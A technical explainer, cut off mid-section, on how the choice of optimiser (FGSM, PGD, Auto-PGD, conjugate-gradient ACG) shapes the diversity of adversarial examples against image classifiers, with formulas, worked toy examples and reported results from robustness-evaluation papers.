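# How the choice of gradient-based optimiser affects the diversity of adversarial examples

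## What does a gradient-based attack search for, and what about it can be diverse?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research on adversarial examples concerns images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that a network labels correctly, and an altered copy that the network mislabels even though people can't see the difference. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they reported that imperceptible, non-random changes to a test image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described the changes as small but deliberately worst-case. Random noise of the same size often leaves a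 model's output almost unchanged, so an attacker has to search for a harmful change.

An adversarial attack is a program that does this searching, and many of the strongest attacks are optimisation methods. They compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each pixel value would affect the model's output, and use it to alter the image in repeated steps. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Two optimisers that start from the same image, with the same model and number of steps, can produce different altered images, and one may find an adversarial example where the other finds none.

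### The search problem

A classifier takes an image *x*, represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, scores each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs.

Suppose the model correctly assigns an image *x*<sub>orig</sub> to class *c*. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the attacker's task as a constrained maximisation:

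$$\max_{x \in [0,1]^n} L(g(x), c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x_{\text{orig}}, x) \le \varepsilon$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the list of class scores, *d* is a distance, ε is the attacker's budget, and *L* is a loss function that grows as the model gets closer to an error. The inputs that satisfy the constraints form the feasible region. An adversarial example is any point in that region that the model assigns to a class other than *c*.

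Most of the work on optimisers and diversity uses the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. The feasible region is then a box. Each pixel value may move up or down by ε, as long as it stays between 0 and 1. The customary budgets are ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny images in ten and a hundred classes, and ε = 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a CIFAR pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. (The main paper on conjugate-gradient attacks, by Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, calls ε the "diameter" of this region, but its formulas make ε half the width.)

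A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 such values, so the box has 3,072 dimensions and 2<sup>3072</sup> corners, where every pixel value is at its lowest or highest allowed setting. That is too many to check, and no efficient alternative is known, since deciding exactly whether the box contains an adversarial example is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Attacks therefore use local search. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), steps along the gradient or its sign and moves any point that has left the box back to the nearest point inside. Auto-PGD (APGD) adds momentum and adjusts the step size automatically. The loss can have many separate peaks within the box, so where an attack ends up depends on where it started and how the optimiser moves.

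### What the attack maximises

Misclassification is a yes-or-no matter and offers no slope to climb, which is why attacks maximise a loss function instead. Three losses recur in this literature. Let *z*<sub>i</sub> be the model's score for class *i*, and *p*<sub>c</sub> the probability that the model derives from the scores for the correct class. Then

$$\text{CE} = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

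$$\text{CW} = \max_{i \ne c} z_i - z_c$$

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \ne c} z_i - z_c}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where π<sub>1</sub> and π<sub>3</sub> are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. CW takes its name from Carlini and Wagner, who listed seven candidate objectives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). One of them was a difference of class scores, aimed at a wrong class that the attacker picks in advance. The version above aims at whichever wrong class currently scores highest. DLR, the difference of logits ratio, is Croce and Hein's own proposal ("logit" is another word for a class score).

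Suppose a model gives a picture of a cat scores of (5, 3, 1) for cat, dog and frog. The CW loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the cat score, so it is 3 − 5 = −2. One attack step changes the scores to (4.5, 2.5, 3), which raises the loss to 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 and makes frog the leading wrong class. A further step changes the scores to (3.5, 1, 4), and the loss becomes 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. The loss is now positive, so the model outputs "frog" and the attack has succeeded. The CW target class is the wrong class with the highest score at a given point, and in this example it switched from dog to frog. Cross-entropy has no single target class, because its gradient pushes towards all the wrong classes at once, each in proportion to its current probability.

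The choice of loss can make an attack fail regardless of the optimiser. Multiplying the cat scores by ten, to (50, 30, 10), changes no predictions. DLR stays at −0.5 and CW goes from −2 to −20, but cross-entropy falls from 0.14 to about two billionths, and its gradient nearly vanishes. Croce and Hein found this problem in a defended CIFAR-10 model, where the cross-entropy gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value and PGD was ineffective until they divided the model's scores by a constant. A comparison of optimisers therefore has to use the same loss for all of them.

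### Counting successes, and missing them

Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Yamamura and colleagues calculate the attack success rate as 100% minus robust accuracy, so it includes images that the model gets wrong even without an attack. Against a model with 85% ordinary accuracy, every attack therefore has a success rate of at least 15%. This makes the difference between two attacks' success rates on the same model more informative than either rate alone.

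An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. Each adversarial example it finds proves that the model fails on that image, but a better search might also succeed on images where it found none. Weak attacks have often made models look more robust than they are. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon refuted most papers that proposed a defence. Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks, on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

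Implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how close they came, over a range of budgets, to the best results any tested attack achieved. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They trace such gaps to details such as the choice of loss and the number of restarts.

A restart is a fresh run of an attack on the same image, usually from another starting point, and the attack counts as successful if any run succeeds. Restarts are the simplest remedy for a search that converges to a poor local maximum. Yamamura and colleagues (2022) use "five restarts" to mean five runs in total, one from the centre of the box and four from random points, with 100 steps each.

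Most of the models under attack were produced by adversarial training, a defence that generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. This takes many examples, so defenders also want fast attacks. Many such models are available through RobustBench, a public leaderboard and model collection. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, reported more than 120 evaluations and more than 80 downloadable models in 2021. They accept only models that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude defences that merely obstruct the gradient. Yamamura and colleagues drew 64 models from RobustBench in 2022 and 30 in 2024, so their results concern models whose gradients are usable and on which the quality of the search can make a difference.

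### Four things called diversity

Researchers use the word "diversity" for several properties of an attack that have no necessary connection with one another.

One kind of diversity is the spread of the search points, the inputs that the attack visits along the way. The Diversity Index, a number between 0 and 1, is meant to measure this spread, which is small when the points cluster in one part of the box. Another kind is the variety of wrong classes that the attack approaches. Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, define this "output diversity" as the variation of the CW target class during an attack. A third is how much the final adversarial examples differ when two attacks, or two runs of one attack, both succeed on an image. A fourth is how much two attacks differ in which images they break.

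An image with only two pixel values shows how these can differ. If we measure each pixel's change in units of ε, the box is a square with both coordinates running from −1 to 1. In this example, the model answers "dog" wherever the two changes add up to more than 1, and "cat", the correct answer, everywhere else. The leading wrong class is dog in the upper half of the square and frog in the lower half. Four searches could run as follows.

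| Search | Points visited | Spread | Leading wrong class | Final example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | (0.3, 0.1), (0.6, 0.1), (1, 0.1) | small | dog throughout | (1, 0.1) |
| Roaming | (−0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1), (−0.5, 0.9), (1, 0.1) | large | dog throughout | (1, 0.1) |
| Wavering | (0.3, 0.1), (0.3, −0.1), (0.3, 0.1), (0.6, 0.1), (1, 0.1) | small | dog, frog, then dog | (1, 0.1) |
| Upward | (0.1, 0.3), (0.1, 0.6), (0.1, 1) | small | dog throughout | (0.1, 1) |

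All four searches cause the image to be misclassified. The roaming search ranges much more widely than the direct one but finds no new class or adversarial example. The wavering search changes its target class twice while hardly moving. The upward search is exactly as compact as the direct one and has the same single target class, but it ends far from where the direct one does.

Comparing which images two attacks break requires more than one image. Suppose two attacks produce identical adversarial examples for 40 out of 100 images, then one breaks five more and the other breaks a different five. Each attack has a success rate of 45%, and together they reach 50%, even if neither searched widely on any image.

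The same separations appear in real models. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, drew random starting points from the box around images for a defended CIFAR-10 model. The points were scattered in the input space, but the model's scores at them were nearly the same, with an average distance of 0.38 between the score lists of two points. When they instead chose starting points by pushing the scores in random directions, the average distance was 6.41. Scattering starting points in the input space is therefore a poor way to vary the outputs. Their measure of diversity compares whole lists of scores, so it can grow even when the leading wrong class stays the same.

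*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) provides evidence on final examples. One of its attacks raises randomly chosen pixel values and keeps each change that does not lower the loss. With different random seeds, the attack found different successful changes to the same image, and the paper concludes that the problem has many local optima. This is plausible, but the different endpoints are weak evidence for it, because a method that picks pixels at random could stop at different points on one broad slope. The paper also reports the range of objective values that repeated runs reached on each image, which is more direct evidence on this question.

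Croce and Hein point out that two attacks can leave similar robust accuracy and still succeed on different images. In their own results for one CIFAR-10 model, a version of APGD left 35.93% robust accuracy and FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, left 35.41%. All four attacks of AutoAttack together left 34.22%. Therefore, on at least 1.19% of the test images, FAB, the strongest single attack on this model, failed and another attack succeeded.

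Robust accuracy depends only on whether the attack succeeds on each image. An optimiser can spread out its search points, change its target class at every step and end at a new point without lowering robust accuracy. Anyone who claims that a wider search makes a stronger attack needs to measure both the width of the search and the number of images successfully attacked, and needs some reason to think that the wider search caused those successes.

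## How do projected gradient attacks move, and why can their search points bunch together?

Projected gradient attacks differ in step length and in how much of their earlier movement they carry over. Both affect how far apart the search points can be.

Let *f*(*x*) be the loss at the image *x*, and let ∇*f*(*x*) be its gradient, which has one entry for each pixel value. The function "sign" turns positive entries into 1 and negative entries into −1, and leaves zeros unchanged.

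### A single step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes one step from the original image:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{orig}} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla f(x_{\text{orig}}))$$

Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget ε, in the direction given by the gradient's sign. This is because a small change δ raises the loss by about Σ δ<sub>i</sub>*g*<sub>i</sub>, where *g*<sub>i</sub> are the gradient entries. Each term depends on only one pixel value, and each δ<sub>i</sub> must lie between −ε and ε, so the sum is largest when every δ<sub>i</sub> is at its limit and has the same sign as *g*<sub>i</sub>. A pixel value with a slope of 0.001 therefore moves as far as one with a slope of 10, whereas a step along the raw gradient would move them in proportion to their slopes.

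If the loss were exactly linear, the corner that FGSM reaches would be the best point in the whole box, and no further search would be needed. Logistic regression, a simple two-class model, is almost this easy to attack because its loss rises steadily with a linear score. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are harder to attack, especially after adversarial training. When the same researchers trained a network on FGSM examples, its error rate against this single-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

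### Repeated steps and projection

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the FGSM step with a smaller length η and recomputed the gradient each time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{Clip}\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla f(x^{(k)}))\right)$$

"Clip" resets any pixel value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, to the nearest allowed value. This attack was named the basic iterative method, but later papers mostly call it iterative FGSM. The original experiments used a step of one level on the 0 to 255 brightness scale and ran for ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. For ε = 8 that makes ten steps, two more than a pixel value needs to reach its limit. On 50,000 ImageNet images, the iterative attack fooled the Inception v3 network more often than FGSM did when ε was below 48, but it did not improve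 further at larger values of ε.

Iteration helps because the attack can reverse the direction in which it changes a pixel when the sign of that pixel's gradient changes. If no sign changes, all ten steps point in the same direction and the attack ends at the corner that FGSM reaches in one step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) has almost the same formula:

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla f(x^{(k)}))\right)$$

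*P*<sub>S</sub> is the projection onto the feasible region *S*. Under the ℓ∞ distance, *S* is a box, and clipping each pixel value separately gives the same point as projecting onto it, so PGD and iterative FGSM have the same update rule. Authors differ on whether the starting point distinguishes the two methods. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) uses the name PGD for the version with a random start, while Croce and Hein let PGD start either at the original image or at a random point near it. Both definitions keep the step size fixed for the whole run.

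### Momentum FGSM

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) added a memory of earlier gradients, in order to steady the direction of the search and carry it past poor local maxima. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) writes the rule as

$$m^{(k+1)} = \mu\, m^{(k)} + \frac{\nabla f(x^{(k)})}{\lVert \nabla f(x^{(k)}) \rVert_1}$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{Clip}\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(m^{(k+1)})\right)$$

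The denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Dividing by it stops an iteration with a large gradient from dominating the running sum *m*. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old sum is kept, and setting μ = 0 reduces the method to iterative FGSM.

Suppose that μ = 1 and the scaled gradient at one pixel value is 0.0006, then 0.0004, then −0.0003. The running sum after the third iteration is 0.0007, so the pixel value keeps rising even though the current gradient is negative. It starts to fall only when later negative gradients make the running sum negative. Momentum of this kind can carry a search over a dip in the loss, but it also makes the update change sign less often.

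The method takes *T* steps of size ε/*T*. When the search starts from the original image, a pixel value can change by the full ε only at the last iteration, and only if every step moves it in the same direction. The small steps also keep successive search points close together, at most a twentieth of the box's diagonal apart with ten iterations.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein traced several failures of PGD to its fixed step size. The result depended heavily on the value chosen, and the loss stopped rising after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did no better in the end. PGD also moves in the same way whether it has 25 iterations or 1,000, and whether or not the loss is rising. Their replacement, APGD, has the following update:

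$$z^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)} \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla f(x^{(k)}))\right)$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

The point *z* is where PGD would step to next. With α = 0.75, APGD moves three quarters of the way to *z* and adds a quarter of its previous move. The first iteration has no previous move, so it is an ordinary PGD step.

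This momentum differs from that of momentum FGSM, which adds up gradients before taking the sign and then moves each pixel value by a full step. APGD averages positions after taking the sign and projecting, so it can move a pixel value by less than a full step.

The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the box. APGD then decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve it. For a run of *N* iterations, the checkpoints are *w*<sub>j</sub> = ⌈*p*<sub>j</sub>*N*⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up and

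$$p_0 = 0, \quad p_1 = 0.22, \quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06)$$

The first interval takes up 22% of the run. Each later one is shorter by three percentage points until the length reaches its minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if at least one of two conditions holds:

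1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. APGD did not halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition is there to catch cycles. A search that makes three small gains and then one large loss, over and over, raises the loss in exactly 75% of its steps and so escapes the first condition, but it gets nowhere. (Yamamura and colleagues, in the text of their 2024 paper, require both conditions together. Their pseudocode, like Croce and Hein's, requires only one.)

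After halving its step size, APGD goes back to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. The table shows the rule applied over 100 iterations. Its last column assumes a halving at every checkpoint, which gives the smallest step sizes the rule allows.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rises needed to escape condition 1 | Smallest possible step size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
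| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/128 |

Croce and Hein designed APGD's long first phase to explore the whole feasible region and its later phases to refine the best point. This schedule makes the attack stronger. They compared APGD on 43 models with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. With the CW loss, APGD left lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 37 models. Its average was 49.46%, against 50.42% for PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, which was most often the best of the six. That version used the same momentum as APGD, so the improvement must come from the changing step size and the returns to the best point. The exceptions were mainly models whose defences obscure the gradient, where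 a fixed step of 2ε worked best.

However, we can't tell from a higher success rate whether the first phase explores the box as intended. A step as wide as the box makes this possible, but how far the search moves depends on the gradient.

### Why a step of 2ε leads to a corner

This argument follows from the update rules, not from experiments. The attack keeps each pixel value between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, which are at most 2ε apart. If the gradient is positive, a step of 2ε raises the value to at least *l* + 2ε, wherever it started. That is at or above *u*, so the projection sets the value to *u*. In the same way, a negative gradient leads to *l*. If no gradient entry is zero, every pixel value ends at one of its limits, so the projected point is a corner of the box.

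The next PGD point therefore depends on the attack's current position only through the signs of the gradient there. Two runs that start at different random points but have the same gradient signs will land on the same corner after one step. This is also true of APGD's first step.

Now compare two successive corners. Suppose that the image has *n* pixel values, that each has a range of the same width *w*, and that *m* of them flip from one limit to the other. Each flip adds *w*² to the squared distance, so

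$$\text{distance} = w\sqrt{m}, \qquad \text{diagonal} = w\sqrt{n}, \qquad \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{diagonal}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

For a CIFAR image with ε = 8/255, *w* is 16/255 and *n* is 3,072, so the diagonal is about 3.48. If a quarter of the pixel values flip, the point moves half the diagonal, or 1.74. If half of them flip, as would happen on average if each sign were chosen by coin toss, it moves 71% of the diagonal.

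Because of the square root, the points come very close together only when the signs are very stable. Two corners lie within a tenth of the diagonal of each other only if the sign flips for at most 1% of the pixel values, or about 30 of the 3,072.

Very dark and very bright pixels have narrower ranges, so they add less to the squared distance when they flip. A pixel with a value of 3, for example, has a range of 11 levels instead of 16 and adds a little under half as much.

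### What averaging does to the move

APGD visits a corner at its first iteration but not necessarily afterwards. If a pixel value has been at its upper limit for two iterations and its gradient then turns negative, PGD with a step of 2ε would move it all the way to the lower limit. APGD moves it three quarters of the way, because the value did not move in the previous iteration and there is no momentum to add. If a quarter of the pixel values flip like this and the rest stay at their limits, the search point moves by three eighths of the diagonal, compared with half under PGD. If the new signs persist, the next iteration completes the move.

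Averaging has a stronger effect on a pixel value whose gradient changes sign at every iteration. With PGD it swings across its whole range each time. With APGD it settles into a smaller swing. Measure its position from 0 at the lower limit to 1 at the upper, and suppose that it alternates between a high position *h* and a low position 1 − *h*. On the way up, *z* is 1 and the previous move was from *h* down to 1 − *h*, so the update rule gives

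$$h = (1-h) + 0.75\,[1-(1-h)] + 0.25\,[(1-h)-h]$$

The solution is *h* = 5/7. The pixel value then swings between 2/7 and 5/7 of its range, 43% of the distance it would cover under PGD.

### An example with two pixel values

Take the same square box as in the earlier two-pixel example, and call the two changes, in units of ε, *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>. A step of 2ε then has length 2. Suppose that the loss is

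$$f(u_1, u_2) = 2u_1 + u_2 - 2u_2^2 - 2$$

and that the model misclassifies the image wherever this is above zero. The gradient is (2, 1 − 4*u*<sub>2</sub>). The first pixel value should always go up, while the second should go up when it is below 0.25 and down when it is above. Both attacks start at the original image.

| Iteration | Gradient signs | PGD with a fixed step of 2ε | Loss | APGD | Loss |
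|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0) | −2 | (0, 0) | −2 |
| 1 | +, + | (1, 1) | −1 | (1, 1) | −1 |
| 2 | +, − | (1, −1) | −3 | (1, −0.25) | −0.375 |
| 3 | +, + | (1, 1) | −1 | (1, 0.375) | 0.094 |

At the second iteration, APGD computes the second pixel value as 1 + 0.75 × (−1 − 1) + 0.25 × (1 − 0) = −0.25. At the third, it computes −0.25 + 0.75 × (1 + 0.25) + 0.25 × (−0.25 − 1) = 0.375. The gradient signs happen to be the same for both attacks throughout.

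The first pixel value reaches its upper limit immediately and stays there, so it adds nothing to the distance between successive points. The second flips between its limits, so PGD moves a distance of 2 each time, which is 71% of the diagonal. PGD alternates between the same two corners forever, and neither is an adversarial example. APGD's moves shrink from 1.25 to 0.625, and it finds an adversarial example at the third iteration.

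The example favours short moves because its adversarial examples lie in a strip along the right-hand edge that does not reach a corner. If the loss had a higher peak at a distant corner, the same damping could keep a search from reaching it. If the gradient with respect to the second pixel value had been positive everywhere, both attacks would have reached (1, 1) at the first iteration and stayed there.

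### When the points stay close together

A sign step of 2ε can therefore produce very short moves. If the gradient signs barely change from one search point to the next, few pixel values flip and the points stay close together, however large the step. In the extreme case, the attack sits at a corner where every gradient entry points out of the box, and projection cancels the whole step, whatever its size. Such a corner is a local maximum, since any small change that stays inside the box lowers the loss. The bunched points then mean that the search has converged, although the loss may be higher elsewhere in the box.

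Late in an APGD run, the points would bunch together even if the signs changed constantly, because the steps are small. A sign step of size ε/8 changes each pixel value by at most ε/8, so it covers at most a sixteenth of the diagonal of the ε-ball. Croce and Hein wanted a local search at this stage. Bunching during the first 22 iterations, when the step size is always 2ε, is more surprising and would suggest that the signs are stable.

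Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks respond largely linearly to small input changes. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so this gives some reason to expect the gradient's signs to stay stable. Yamamura and colleagues found in 2022 that APGD's successive points lay closer together than those of their conjugate-gradient attack, which used the same step-size rule, and that APGD lost more of its movement to projection. They suggest that gradient-based attacks tend to keep moving towards the same local optimum, which may lie outside the box. Their measurements are consistent with few signs changing, but APGD's averaging also shortens its moves, and the conjugate-gradient attack doesn't use averaging. The distances therefore can't separate the two causes. Counting how many gradient signs change at each iteration would be a more direct test.

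## How does conjugate-gradient search choose a different step?

PGD takes the signs of the current gradient, so its search points bunch together when those signs hardly change. A conjugate-gradient method uses the vector formed by adding β times the previous search direction to the gradient, where β depends on how the gradient changed during the last step. An attack that uses the signs of this vector can therefore go to a different corner of the box from PGD, even when both have the same gradient.

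Yamamura and colleagues trace the conjugate-gradient method to Hestenes and Stiefel, who published it in 1952 for solving systems of linear equations. For the systems it handles, solving the equations means finding the peak of a quadratic function. The method was originally meant to reach that one peak in few steps, not to search widely.

### Zigzagging on a stretched hill

Steepest ascent moves along the gradient and stops at the highest point on that line. Finding this point precisely is called an exact line search. On a perfectly round hill the gradient points at the summit, so one step is enough. On a stretched hill it usually points elsewhere. Take

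$$f(x_1, x_2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_1^2 + 10x_2^2\right)$$

The summit is at (0, 0), where *f* is 0, and the hill curves ten times as sharply along *x*<sub>2</sub> as along *x*<sub>1</sub>. The gradient is (−*x*<sub>1</sub>, −10*x*<sub>2</sub>). At the point (10, 1) it is (−10, −10), although the summit lies in the direction (−10, −1). The highest point on the line along the gradient from (10, 1) is (90/11, −9/11), where the gradient is (−90/11, 90/11).

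The two gradients are at right angles, as they always are after an exact line search. The search stops where the slope along the line is zero, so the new gradient has no component in the old direction. Steepest ascent therefore zigzags. In this example, each of its steps multiplies the distance to the summit by 9/11, while the conjugate-gradient method reaches the summit in two steps.

| Step | Steepest ascent | *f* | Conjugate gradient | *f* |
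|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (10, 1) | −55 | (10, 1) | −55 |
| 1 | (8.18, −0.82) | −36.8 | (8.18, −0.82) | −36.8 |
| 2 | (6.69, 0.67) | −24.6 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (5.48, −0.55) | −16.5 | | |
| 10 | (1.34, 0.13) | −0.99 | | |

A more stretched hill makes the difference larger. If the curvatures differed by a factor of 1,000 and the search started at (1000, 1), ten steps of steepest ascent would cover only 2% of the distance to the top. Problems with such unequal curvatures are called "ill-conditioned". Yamamura and colleagues argue that ill-conditioning sometimes weakens attacks based on steepest descent, and they give this as a reason for trying conjugate gradients.

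### Conjugate directions

Zigzagging wastes steps because each step partly undoes the one before. The first step above finds the best point along (−1, −1). The second step moves along (−1, 1), which changes the slope along (−1, −1), so the search has to move in that direction again.

Conjugate directions avoid this. Let the matrix *A* hold the curvatures of the quadratic, which in the example means 1 and 10 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Two directions *d* and *e* are conjugate if

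$$d^{\top} A e = 0$$

or, in the example, if *d*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + 10*d*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> = 0. A move along *e* changes the gradient by a multiple of *Ae*, so this condition means that the move leaves the slope along *d* unchanged. A search that has already reached the highest point along *d* can then move along *e* without having to correct its position along *d* afterwards.

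Suppose that a quadratic has *n* variables and a single peak, and that the search makes *n* exact line searches along *n* mutually conjugate directions. The slope is then zero along all of them. Since *n* such directions span the whole space, the gradient itself must be zero, and the search is at the summit. The conjugate-gradient method therefore needs at most *n* steps. (Yamamura and colleagues write "less than *n*", but the example has two variables and takes exactly two steps.)

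To find these directions, the method combines the new gradient *g*<sup>(k)</sup> with the previous direction *s*<sup>(k−1)</sup>:

$$s^{(k)} = g^{(k)} + \beta^{(k)} s^{(k-1)}$$

It doesn't need to know *A* to choose β, because the change in the gradient carries the same information. Let *y*<sup>(k−1)</sup> = *g*<sup>(k−1)</sup> − *g*<sup>(k)</sup>. On a quadratic, *y* equals *A* times the last move, so the new direction is conjugate to that move if its inner product with *y* is zero. (The inner product ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) Setting ⟨*s*<sup>(k)</sup>, *y*<sup>(k−1)</sup>⟩ to zero and solving for β gives the Hestenes–Stiefel formula:

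$$\beta^{(k)} = -\frac{\langle g^{(k)}, y^{(k-1)} \rangle}{\langle s^{(k-1)}, y^{(k-1)} \rangle}$$

With exact line searches on a quadratic, a direction chosen this way is also conjugate to all earlier ones, so the method has to store only the previous direction.

In the example, the first direction is the first gradient, (−10, −10), and

$$y = (-10, -10) - \left(-\tfrac{90}{11}, \tfrac{90}{11}\right) = \left(-\tfrac{20}{11}, -\tfrac{200}{11}\right)$$

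$$\beta = -\frac{-16200/121}{200} = \frac{81}{121}$$

$$s = \left(-\tfrac{90}{11}, \tfrac{90}{11}\right) + \tfrac{81}{121}(-10, -10) = \left(-\tfrac{1800}{121}, \tfrac{180}{121}\right)$$

The new direction is a multiple of (−10, 1). The search is at (90/11, −9/11), a multiple of (10, −1), so the direction points straight at the summit.

Most functions aren't quadratic and have no fixed *A*. Nonlinear conjugate-gradient methods keep the same rule for *s* and compute *y* afresh at each step, which tells them about the curvature along the last move only. They also use several formulas for β. Two of the best known are

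$$\beta_{\text{FR}} = \frac{\lVert g^{(k)} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert g^{(k-1)} \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \beta_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\langle g^{(k)}, g^{(k)} - g^{(k-1)} \rangle}{\lVert g^{(k-1)} \rVert_2^2}$$

after Fletcher and Reeves, and Polak and Ribière. Both give 81/121 in the example, and with exact line searches they agree with Hestenes–Stiefel on every such quadratic. On other functions the formulas can give very different values.

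### The Auto Conjugate Gradient attack

Yamamura and colleagues explained in the slides for their 2022 talk that conjugate gradients are the usual second choice when steepest descent works badly, and that they tried them "in the hope of achieving search diversification". Their attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), starts with *s*<sup>(0)</sup> = ∇*f*(*x*<sup>(0)</sup>), so its first step is an ordinary PGD step. At each later iteration it computes

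$$y^{(k-1)} = \nabla f(x^{(k-1)}) - \nabla f(x^{(k)})$$

$$\beta^{(k)} = \frac{\langle -\nabla f(x^{(k)}), y^{(k-1)} \rangle}{\langle s^{(k-1)}, y^{(k-1)} \rangle}$$

$$s^{(k)} = \nabla f(x^{(k)}) + \beta^{(k)} s^{(k-1)}$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)} \cdot \text{sign}(s^{(k)})\right)$$

If the denominator of β is zero, ACG sets β to 0 and follows the gradient. It also allows negative values of β, while some versions of the conjugate-gradient method replace them with zero.

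ACG uses APGD's step-size rule instead of a line search, which would require another evaluation of the network for each trial step. Under this rule, the search returns to the best point found so far whenever the step size is halved. In their 2024 pseudocode, Yamamura and colleagues also restore the point that preceded the best one and the direction that led to the best one, so that the next β is computed from two consecutive search points.

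Unlike APGD, ACG doesn't average its new position with earlier ones, so it moves from corner to corner as long as the step size is 2ε and no entry of *s* is zero. The distance it moves depends on how many entries of *s* change sign, rather than how many entries of the gradient do.

### When the signs differ from the gradient's

In the quadratic example, the gradient at the second point is about (−8.2, 8.2) and the conjugate-gradient direction is about (−14.9, 1.5). Both have the signs (−, +), so PGD and ACG would take the same step. The conjugate-gradient direction was better because its first entry was about ten times the size of its second, but the sign function discards this ratio. The usual remedy for ill-conditioning depends on such ratios, so ill-conditioning is a weak argument for ACG.

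ACG moves a pixel value in a different direction from PGD only when the previous direction's scaled entry, β*s*<sub>i</sub><sup>(k−1)</sup>, has the opposite sign to the gradient entry *g*<sub>i</sub><sup>(k)</sup> and a larger absolute value. This rarely happens when β is close to zero. When |β| is very large, the gradient has almost no influence, so ACG repeats nearly all the signs of the previous direction if β is positive and reverses them if β is negative.

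Such values do occur. When Yamamura and colleagues averaged |β| over 10,000 images, they found values below 10 at several iterations and around 500 at others. The ratios |*g*<sub>i</sub>/*s*<sub>i</sub>|, also averaged over the images, were mostly below 10. They inferred that successive directions are sometimes almost the same, which would make part of the search redundant. ReACG, their 2024 version of the attack, limits β for this reason. However, taking absolute values removes the sign of β, and a β of −500 would reverse the direction instead of repeating it. A few images with enormous values could also raise the average.

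### A direction that points downhill

β can become large even in a very simple case. Take the square box with two pixel values again, measure the changes *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> in units of ε, and suppose that the loss is

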